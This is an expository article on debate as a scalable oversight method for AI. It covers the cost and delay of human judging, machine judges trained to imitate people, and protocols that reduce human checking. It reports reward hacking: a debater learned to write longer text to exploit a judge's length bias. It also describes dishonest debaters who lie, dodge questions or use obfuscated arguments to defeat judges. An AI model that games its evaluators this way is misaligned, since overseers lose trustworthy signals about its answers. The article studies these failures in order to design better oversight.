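# The cost of human judging in AI debate training, and models trained to imitate the judge

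## How debate training works and why human judging limits it

Debate training is a proposed way of teaching an AI system to answer questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge decides who won, and a learning algorithm adjusts both systems to win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work has become too difficult or too plentiful to inspect directly.

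A system can learn to label images by copying a person's labels. A person cannot perform a backflip in a robot's body but can tell a good one from a bad one, and a system can learn from that judgment. Some answers, though, contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could be trained to point out the flaws, but a flaw it alleges may be bogus, and so may the rebuttal. Under the debate proposal, the two systems keep answering each other until the remaining point of dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

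### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may coincide.
3. The debaters alternate short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

A debate is one complete game, a turn is a single statement, and the verdict is the judge's decision. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

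Their example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins. The judge could have felt sure of Bali and then of Alaska, each time without knowing a fact that mattered. The debate therefore ends when a debater gives up, not when the judge feels certain.

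This exchange leaves out many relevant points, such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question form a tree too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. If Alice abandons her line halfway and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The path is evidence about the whole tree only if both players are good at choosing it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which retells the same example, points out that when debaters predict badly which lines of argument will win, they miss important considerations and the quality of the answers drops.

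Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show which questions a limited judge could settle with the help of debate. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns true or false. Without debaters, H can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly. If one debater may supply a supporting argument x for a question q, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x). These make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check but perhaps not to find. Adding an opponent's reply y gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some argument survives every reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

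Counting primes shows how debate works. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For numbers of up to n bits there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the halving takes only about n rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. This result assumes ideal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and a judge who never errs. The assumption about the judge is harder to defend when a model replaces a person.

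### Self-play and the central claim

The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, as programs have done in Go, chess and Dota 2. One set of weights can be used for both Alice and Bob. After each debate the verdict becomes a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of statements that won. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched. As Alice improves, Bob has to improve too, so neither gets far enough ahead to tell lies the other can't refute.

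The idea that winning should go with telling the truth rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, so an opponent can refute it by finding one inconsistency. They illustrate the claim with a game in which two people see a photograph and the judge does not. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing that the photograph shows a dog, has to call the spot a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and Bob then needs another lie that fits both the first one and the rest of the picture.

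If the claim holds, one can hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. Training may not reach that equilibrium. Irving and his co-authors describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a copy that has gone back to lying.

The claim is also empirical, and it depends on who is judging. Debate helps judges reach better answers than they could produce alone if they can follow arguments they could not have invented. But judges who accept whatever flatters their prejudices reward debaters for flattering them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore treats debate as an amplifier that probably works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though it offers the threshold as an intuition. A cheaper substitute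 that judges slightly worse than a person might fall below that threshold.

### One verdict per debate

In the standard game, the person gives one verdict on the whole debate. Irving and his co-authors contrast this with amplification, a related proposal in which a person breaks a question into subquestions and training uses feedback on each step. They also considered treating each turn of a debate as the work of a separate agent, with a winner for every pair of statements. They saw a difficulty with this, because an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but struggles to say which moves were mistakes. Some experiments involve the judge before the verdict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges could question the debaters, and one recorded cause of wrong verdicts was the correct debater's failure to address those questions.

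Once trained, the model can stop after rule 2 and give its answer without a debate. The cost of judging therefore arises during training, which is also when the most debates take place.

Here the comparison with Go stops being encouraging. One can regard AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, as a debater whose judge is the rulebook: each move is a claim, each countermove a rebuttal, and at the end somebody counts the points. A computer does the counting at practically no cost, so a developer can generate as many games as the hardware allows. No rulebook says whether Bob's remark about passports beat Alice's. Someone has to read the exchange and decide, and every such item that a developer puts to a person during training, a human query, takes time and money. (The one machine-learning experiment in the 2018 paper, on handwritten digits, avoided the expense by using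 an image classifier as the judge.)

### Two early statements of the problem

Irving and colleagues note briefly that human time is expensive and that there may not be enough of it to judge every debate. They propose collecting human verdicts on some debates, training a model to predict them, and letting the model judge most of the rest. They call this model a reward predictor, though "imitated judge" is more descriptive. The idea came from earlier work on learning from human preferences, in which a model trained on people's comparisons supplied the reward. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, likewise says that the judges should eventually be humans "or models trained from sparse human judgements".

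A modest number of verdicts should be enough, the argument goes, because judging debates is easier than debating. The debaters have to find the passport problem and the answer to it, while the predictor sees both and only has to predict which side a person would choose. It can therefore be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Developers can also check it by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

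This argument is reasonable, but it implies only that the judge needs less data than the debaters. The judge could still need a great deal, since self-play uses an enormous number of games. The argument also depends on the difficulty of judging staying fixed. Debaters improve during training, so their later debates may be quite unlike the early ones the judge model learned from. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, and the OpenAI announcement lists it among the problems that debate does not try to address.

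According to the 2018 paper, training a model to predict human verdicts reduces debate's disadvantage in speed, but competing with pure simulation "may still be challenging". A rival developer might train a capable system by self-play in a simulated environment that has little to do with human goals. Such an environment may produce training examples much faster than people can answer questions, even if the resulting system is unsafe.

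In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, called this concern training competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. Hubinger distinguished this from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system is good enough to do the work people want from advanced AI. A method can meet one standard and fail the other. He argued that both matter for safety, because a harmless method that is too expensive for anyone to use would change little.

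Hubinger takes the record of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft as a sign that it is a fairly competitive way to train. But debate, unlike those games, needs a human in the loop, which sharply reduces the amount of training data a developer can collect. The method therefore needs much better sample efficiency, meaning that the model has to learn more from each debate. Hubinger mentions the same remedy, a supervised model that predicts human judging, but adds, without naming specific concerns, that it "could raise many of its own additional safety and/or competitiveness concerns".

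Human judging has remained scarce since both texts appeared. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes human time as typically one of the most expensive resources in oversight, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a choice between expensive human labels and machine labels that can be brittle.

### Machine judges and their errors

A developer can get a language model to judge debates by training it on human verdicts, which makes it an imitated judge, or by giving it instructions without that training, which makes it a prompted judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built an imitated judge by further training OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two earlier sets of experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues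 (2026) used a prompted judge, a small Gemini model that stayed unchanged while the debaters learned.

The prompted judge is cheaper because it uses no human verdicts, but there is also less reason to expect its verdicts to match a person's. Arnesen and colleagues rejected the unmodified GPT-4-Turbo partly because it was poorly calibrated. It was right less often than its stated probabilities implied. The model was also too agreeable. In consultancy, a comparison condition where one AI argues for one answer with no opponent, it sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

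People and prompted models can also respond differently to the same kind of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both judge arguments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The comparison is not quite even, because these two models started with far less room to improve, but it still gives reason not to assume that a capable model judges as a person would.

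All judges, human or machine, make mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes can matter more for training than their number. Random errors, such as a tired judge misreading a transcript, average out over many debates. Suppose a judge names the wrong winner with probability *e*, whatever the debaters say. The debater who deserves to win then does so with probability 1 − *e* and the other wins with probability *e*, a difference of 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is 0.2, the advantage of arguing well shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Learning then takes more debates but still goes in the right direction. If the judge is a model whose verdicts vary between runs, a developer can also average several verdicts. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes on each debate to smooth the reward.

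A systematic error recurs for the same kind of input, so training can teach the debaters to produce that input. In the same experimenters' preliminary runs, the judge tended to favour longer text. The debater in the role of critic learned to write at greater length and was soon winning on almost every problem, so the experimenters had to impose a word limit. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through the judge's errors instead of through better answers. Averaging votes doesn't remove a bias they all share, and further training only makes the debater better at exploiting it.

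People also make systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause such errors in oversight, and a post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats them as a weak point of debate even when people do all the judging. The post considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and raises the problem of which questions that fraction is measured over. Trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, and most of those could fall within the fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little protection.

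A model trained to imitate the judge can learn these human errors from its training data and add some that no person would make. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument has to assume that "(simulated) human inputs", which include those from an imitated judge, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually come up. Neither Irving and his co-authors nor Hubinger offered evidence that this assumption holds for an imitated judge, or estimated how many human verdicts it would take to make it hold. They also left open whether imitation still saves human time once the errors it adds are accounted for.

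## Estimating the human and computing cost of a debate training run

How much human time an imitated judge can save depends on how much the run would use without one. A rough estimate needs six quantities:

*cost of the run = N × s × k × (m ÷ 60) × w + N × c*

- *N* is the number of debates in the run.
- *s* is the share of them that people judge, from 0 to 1.
- *k* is the number of people who judge each of those debates.
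- *m* is the number of minutes a person takes to reach a verdict.
- *w* is the hourly pay.
- *c* is the computing cost of one debate, which covers the debaters' turns, the updates to their weights and any machine judge.

The first term is the judges' pay and the second is computing.

*N* is larger than the number of questions, because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. Kenton and colleagues picked a random turn in a debate, kept everything before it fixed, and had the model write several alternatives from that point. Each alternative needs its own verdict, so it counts toward *N* as a separate debate. Thirty-two questions with eight alternatives each make 256 debates.

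### An illustrative run

A run of 1,000 training steps with 256 debates per step has 256,000 debates. If one person judges each debate, spends 20 minutes on it and earns $30 an hour, the judging takes about 85,300 hours and costs $2.56 million, or $10 per verdict. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 43 person-years. The inputs to this estimate are all assumptions, chosen because they are round and not obviously wrong.

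Now suppose people judge only 5,000 debates, and an imitated judge handles the rest. Human work falls to about 1,670 hours and pay to $50,000, roughly a fiftieth of the first figure. (Whether 5,000 verdicts would be enough to train a good imitated judge is another matter.)

| Illustrative case, at $30 an hour | Hours of judging | Pay | Person-years | Waiting time with 256 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
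| 256,000 debates, 10 minutes each | 42,700 | $1.28 million | 21 | 7 days |
| 256,000 debates, 20 minutes each | 85,300 | $2.56 million | 43 | 14 days |
| 256,000 debates, 60 minutes each | 256,000 | $7.68 million | 128 | 42 days |
| 2,560,000 debates (10,000 steps), 20 minutes each | 853,000 | $25.6 million | 427 | 139 days |
| 5,000 debates to train an imitated judge, 20 minutes each | 1,670 | $50,000 | 0.8 | 7 hours |

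Because the quantities are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion. Using three judges per debate instead of one would raise the cost of the 20-minute run to $7.68 million. Paying $100 an hour would instead raise it to $8.5 million.

Computing is harder to price in general, but if a verdict costs $10, judges' pay is the larger expense whenever the computing for one debate costs less than $10. For a few hundred words of argument, it should cost much less. At 50 cents a debate, which is also an assumption, computing comes to $128,000, a twentieth of the pay. If the debaters ran code for hours before making their first statement, judges' pay could become a minor part of the total.

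A machine judge can also use a nontrivial amount of computing. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each debate, which required eight separate readings. In their comparison runs without a critic, the judge's written reasoning began at about 3,000 words per vote, so eight votes came to about 24,000 words on a single solution. They note that giving each debater its own set of weights would double the memory required. Debate also took more training steps to reach its best accuracy than the version without a critic.

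### Waiting for the verdicts

Even an affordable run can be slow. The debaters change after every training step, so in the simplest arrangement the next batch of debates can't start until the judges have finished with the last one. If 256 judges are always available, each judges one debate per step, which adds 20 minutes to the step. Over 1,000 steps, this adds up to 333 hours, or about 14 days.

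Keeping 256 judges always on hand, including nights and weekends, requires a staff of nearly 1,100, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time judge works about 40 of them. If the developer hires only 256 people and they keep office hours, the same 333 hours take more than eight weeks. The estimate also assumes that every verdict takes the average time, but a step lasts as long as its slowest verdict. If one judge in each batch needs an hour, the wait grows to 42 days, although the wage bill hardly changes.

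Once every debate in a batch has a judge, adding more judges doesn't shorten the wait, because each judge has to read a whole debate. Larger batches shorten the total wait by reducing the number of steps. A hundred steps of 2,560 debates cost the same in pay and involve less than a day and a half of waiting, provided that 2,560 judges are available and the debaters learn as well from fewer, larger updates. The developer can also let training continue while verdicts come in, but the debaters then learn from debates by a slightly older version of themselves, and the longer the lag, the less those debates resemble their current ones.

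Waiting also costs money if the hardware sits idle. A cluster rented at, say, $10,000 an hour would cost $3.3 million over those 333 hours, more than the judges earn. A developer with other work for the machines would lose less money but the same amount of time. A model trained to imitate the judge answers in seconds, and people can provide the first verdicts it learns from before the run begins.

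### How long a verdict takes

Evidence for the 20 minutes is thin. In *Writeup*, their account of human debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target for judges to read a debate and decide in at most 10 minutes, and to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. The questions were short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In their earlier free-form debates, even very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably reach the right answer, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and draw attention away from the weak part of the argument. Later work on protocols tries to shorten each check without losing accuracy.

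*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative experiment on what human judges can do. Debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that they had read and the judge had not. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and a session came to about 1,000 words. Reading that much takes perhaps five minutes, and the judge also needs time to think and write to the debaters. Judges received hourly pay whatever their score, but the paper gives neither the rate nor the minutes per verdict. The work described is compatible with twenty minutes per verdict, but also with ten. The $30 wage lacks even that support and is best replaced with a developer's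 own figure.

Their scoring rule gave a judge the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who answered 50–50 at once would score −1. The penalty was small enough that a judge at 90 per cent confidence should ask for another round if it would add about two percentage points. But judges often stopped too early. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates they decided after a single round, and in another 8 per cent they stopped immediately after changing their minds, before either debater could respond. The experimenters suspected that judges were also avoiding the effort of another round, which the scoring rule had not allowed for. Paying judges per verdict or setting a tight time limit would give them more reason to stop early.

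Poor debaters waste a judge's time too. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debates averaged 3.8 rounds and judges scored −1.20 on average, worse than if they had given both answers even odds at the start. Current models argue far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but debaters early in training may still produce long, uninformative exchanges, and a human verdict on one of those costs as much as any other.

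Debate saves judges some reading time. The stories take 20 to 45 minutes to read, according to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same line of research (Bowman, 2023), and the human debates revealed only 3.5 per cent of the text on average. Bowman nevertheless expected reliable judging to be very expensive. A judge who checks every source and step, without trusting the opponent to have raised the right objection, needs something close to a proof, and such debates might be very long.

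### What an accurate verdict is worth

Pay per verdict alone is a misleading measure of cost, because less accurate judges provide less training signal per verdict. If a judge makes random errors at a rate *e*, the difference in win rate between better and worse ways of arguing shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its original size, while the random variation in individual verdicts stays about the same. Training then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many debates to detect the same small difference as it would with a perfect judge.

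In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges were right 84 per cent of the time, which gives a factor of about 2.2. At 90 per cent the factor is 1.6, so a developer could pay the more accurate judge nearly 40 per cent more per verdict and spend the same in total. Half of the participants were right in at least 90 per cent of the human debates they judged. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 they judged between them, though that is a small sample for ranking judges.

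The multiplier is much larger on harder material. The non-experts in Carro and colleagues' experiment reached 57.6 per cent accuracy after a debate, which gives a factor of about 43. At that rate, a model would learn about as much from the 256,000 debates as from 6,000 perfectly judged ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes random errors, and those participants' mistakes were partly tied to what they already believed. The two accuracies come from different questions, so they don't show that one group judged better than the other.

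One obvious way to raise accuracy is to hire more judges per debate. Carro and colleagues tried several methods of combining judgments, and weighted voting worked best for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. That gain of about 19 points compares with 16 for judges working alone. A panel of three triples the pay, which looks expensive for three extra points that may be noise.

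The other is to discard verdicts the judge is unsure about. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges who only read finished debates were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of questions, and they were right on 94 per cent of those. Keeping only those verdicts would raise the cost per verdict kept from $10 to about $15. In the same experiments, judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. If that holds more widely, judges need not be present during the debate and would be much easier to schedule.

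### Finding the judges

The experiments suggest that finding people to do 43 person-years of work may be difficult even with enough money. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, who completed 413 sessions of debate or consultancy between February and August 2023. The illustrative run has about 620 times as many sessions. Bowman said that students came in for several hours a week over several months and regularly discussed how to judge carefully, but still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of questions.

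Cheaper judges are easy to find but may not be suitable. Barnes and colleagues first planned to show transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They worried that even carefully screened workers would rush, so they turned to better judges who could talk to the debaters. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that several independent human evaluations of each of its 60 debates would have been desirable but impractical because of the resources required. At the rates assumed above, three verdicts on each debate would cost only $1,800, so the obstacle was probably finding expert judges, or paying them much more than $30.

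A judge also must not know the answer beforehand, because a verdict that doesn't rely on the debate is weak evidence of who argued better. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question about any story, and they point out that judges become familiar with a subject as they work in it. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate. A training run doesn't need that stricter rule, which was meant to keep the experiment clean, but a full-time judge who takes 20 minutes per verdict judges 6,000 debates a year. The developer has to supply each such judge with 6,000 hard questions that the judge can't already answer. The science-fiction stories solved this problem because nobody knows the plot until they read it, but finding suitable questions in medicine or software would be harder.

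### Rival training signals

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the developer's alternatives. There are three main ones, and they are available for different tasks.

| Training signal | Human time during training | Where a developer can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on single answers | Some for each answer that people rate | Where a person can recognise a good answer | Rewards answers that only look right |
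| An AI judge of single answers | None for each verdict | Almost any task with a written result | The trained model learns to exploit the judge's errors |
| Automatic answer checking | None, once an answer key or test exists | Mathematics, code with tests and similar tasks | Usually checks the result and not the reasoning |
| Debate with human judges | All or part of the debates | Where people can't assess an answer unaided but can follow an argument about it | Cost, delay and supply of judges |

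Automatic checking is much cheaper than debate because a program compares the final answer with a key and returns the reward at once. Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics problems because the key let them measure how well the other reward signals worked. The best accuracy on unseen problems was 77.3 per cent with answer checking, 74.7 with debate before an AI judge, and 72.6 with the AI judge alone. The researchers say one would simply use the key on tasks that have one, and they intend debate for other work, such as summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and decisions that trade one value against another.

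For those tasks, human feedback on single answers is the familiar method. Reading one answer is usually quicker than reading an argument about two, so each rating should cost less. The saving disappears when the rater can't tell whether the answer is right. Bowman described a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctoral training in another field did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

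Michael and colleagues tested a pessimistic version of single-answer feedback by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time in consultancy and 84 per cent in debate, and debate transcripts were only 68 per cent as long. By the calculation above, training needs twice as many verdicts at 74 per cent accuracy as at 84 per cent. Because its transcripts are also longer, consultancy would need about three times as much reading to teach the same amount. Ordinary human feedback is not this bad, since the consultant was forced to argue for a false answer half the time and a real model wouldn't be. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about equally accurate with the two methods, at 78 per cent for debate and 80 for consultancy.

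Training on human feedback, as developers practise it, already relies on a model trained on human ratings. A fair comparison would therefore set it against debate judged by a model trained to imitate human judges, rather than debate in which people judge each round themselves.

Using an AI judge without human verdicts eliminates judges' wages and most of the delay, but the AI judge still makes errors. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the experimenters resorted to a jury of AI models. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of its decisions, and they did not base their main findings on it. Disagreement among judges doesn't prove that the majority is wrong, but without human verdicts the experimenters could not check.

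### Can a developer afford human judging?

The argument that human judging rules out debate training depends on how many debates training would need. Programs that learned board games by self-play played millions of games. Judging five million debates at $10 a verdict would cost $50 million and take 833 person-years of work. The delay would be worse than the expense, since at 256 debates a step the run would spend about nine months waiting for verdicts. These figures quantify Hubinger's concern about sample efficiency. A competitor who trains on mathematics and code with answer keys avoids both the expense and the delay, and may hope that the skills carry over to tasks without answer keys.

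Board games may be a poor guide, though, because those programs started from scratch. A debater starts as a language model that can already argue, so it could need far fewer games. For a developer with a $100 million computing budget for a training run, the illustrative run's $2.56 million would add less than 3 per cent. Even at $100 an hour, judging would add less than 9 per cent. These figures suggest that wages alone would not make a run of a few hundred thousand debates impossible for a large laboratory, though they plainly would for a university group.

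The delay and the supply of judges are harder to dismiss. Finishing the judging in two weeks would take over a thousand trained people working in shifts, and a smaller staff would need months. In a close race, the delay could use up the lead that Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness is meant to protect. Spending more would shorten the wait only if developers could hire more people who judge well, and the experiments so far have relied on small groups whom researchers selected and coached.

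These proportions also affect how many errors a model imitating the judge can make and still be worth using. If the model is right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people, and its extra errors are random, training needs about 1.5 times as many debates, or about 120,000 more. At a total cost of 50 cents per machine-judged debate, the extra debates add about $60,000, a small part of the $2.5 million saved on wages. This calculation leaves out systematic errors, which more debates would not correct.

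## Designing debates so that people check less

The estimates so far assume that a person reads a whole debate before judging it. A developer can save human time by changing the rules so that the debaters do most of the reading and the person settles only one small point.

The halving that Alice and Bob used to count primes works for other long calculations too. Suppose Alice has done a calculation with 10,000 steps and Bob thinks her result is wrong. She states the intermediate result after step 5,000, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this within that half. Fourteen rounds of halving leave a single step, such as one multiplication, and the person checks whether Alice did it correctly. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 rounds, and the person would still check only one step.

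### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this idea to tasks in which some steps need human judgment. Its example is a language model that drafts a law or a legal contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge what counts as right. But having experts read an entire contract for each training label would be far too expensive. Under the proposed rules, a person reads the same small number of sentences however long the contract is.

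In the formal model, the two debaters are *provers*, and the judge is a *verifier*, a procedure that decides the winner by fixed rules. Human judgment is an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The model also includes instructions that someone with unlimited patience could follow to check the whole contract, consulting the oracle whenever a step needs judgment.

The triple (prover time, verifier time, queries) describes a debate protocol. Prover time is the computation an honest debater needs, verifier time is the computation the verifier needs, and queries is the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle. A protocol is "doubly-efficient" if the honest debater and the verifier both need only modest computation, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

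Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers instructions that take *T* steps and *S* units of memory. For these there is a protocol with the values

(O(*T* log *T*), O(*S* log *T*), O(1)).

Ignoring constant factors, which O notation leaves out, an honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to carry out the instructions once. The O(1) means that the number of human queries doesn't grow with *T*, and in the halving protocol behind the theorem, that number is one. *S* appears in the verifier's time because Alice must state the memory's entire contents at each midpoint, and the verifier reads about log *T* of these snapshots.

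In a variant called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step and Bob names one that he disputes. The verifier looks only at that step and the earlier results it depends on.

### What counts as human cost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the human judging that training requires by counting the verifier's queries. The debaters need human judgments too, since Alice can't check a clause without knowing what a person would say about it, but they predict those judgments from what they learned in pretraining and self-play. Only the verifier's queries go to a real person. After training, nobody answers queries. The model still runs the debate, and users rely on Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, so this version requires computation in use that the 2018 proposal avoids.

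Doubly-efficient debate reduces how much a person reads for each verdict, which is the *m* in the cost formula. It doesn't reduce the number of verdicts, because the original game already needed only one per debate. If checking a step took two minutes instead of 20, judging the illustrative run would take about 8,500 hours and cost $256,000, a tenth of the earlier estimate.

The saving is less certain when people disagree. The same paper models disagreement with an oracle that returns yes with some probability. In its example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, Alice excludes a study for a methodological flaw and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree the flaw exists. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

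Over a long argument, Alice could shift each probability by an amount too small to notice and still reverse the conclusion. To rule this out, the theorem limits the conclusion's sensitivity to *K*, meaning that if no probability changes by more than some small amount, the chance of a yes at the end must change by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human queries grows as *K*², so the method saves queries only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for an argument with 10,000 steps. For some arguments, *K* is as large as the number of steps.

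Even a constant number of human answers can take a lot of time. Estimating a share near three-quarters to within ten percentage points takes about 70 raters, by ordinary sampling statistics. At two minutes each, that is 140 minutes per debate, seven times as long as the 20-minute verdict it was meant to replace. The constants in the published protocol require far more answers, about 20 million when *K* is 1. Such constants are usually far larger than necessary, though, and the researchers advise trusting the different ones in their computer-checked proof. The theorem also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least three debates in five. If verdicts were no better than that, training would need about 25 times as many debates as with a perfect judge.

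### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer. The debate can be any length.

If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the verifier must read at least log₂ *n* bits, because each bit it reads can at most double the number of places it might look. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate she got wrong. The verifier reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs.

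The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The judge needs to read only on the order of log *n* bits, and choosing at random which bits to read hardly improves on that. For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a lower limit of around 20 bits. For a computation with a trillion gates, the upper limit would be only 43.

The paper concludes that the human judge's work grows only with log *n*, but it measures that work in bits rather than human judgments. In the trillion-gate case, 40 of the 43 bits are the address of the disputed gate, which software can look up, and checking the other three takes only trivial logic. This is good evidence that two debaters can direct a judge to the disputed point using few bits. It doesn't show how long a person then needs to judge that point, or how often the person is right. The paper lists as open problems the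 effect of human value judgments on the query count, debaters with limited computing power, and whether real language models show the same scaling.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can find any mistake by redoing Alice's work, because she must be able to write out all of it. For a large piece of software, she would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection. She would write much less if she stated a few broad subclaims and expanded only the one that Bob disputes. But Bob may then know that she is wrong without being able to say where the mistake is.

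Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with a large number that Alice falsely says is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime. Alice divides the range where a factor must lie into, say, ten intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. To find a false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. He can only guess, and most guesses let Alice win. The problem had already appeared, unplanned, in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

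In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one small claim. Alice receives a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and Bob receives smaller penalties during the debate for probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

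In the example, Bob can give each interval a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. If Alice knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, she will usually pick a true subclaim, and his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same one level down, it will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing by bluffing even though Bob never finds the flaw.

The guarantee's two main conditions are that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in an honest argument and that the argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose a conclusion depends on most published studies supporting a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn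 the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all *q* subclaims to be true, ρ is *q*, because one hidden mistake is enough to make it false.

An honest prover with only an unstable argument loses, even if the argument is correct. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from false ones, and they suggest that debaters could hand mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program. Bob's computing also increases about eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so Alice can use only a few at a time. And although the proof establishes that a good enough Bob exists, its method of constructing him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability wrongly.)

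### How many debates training needs

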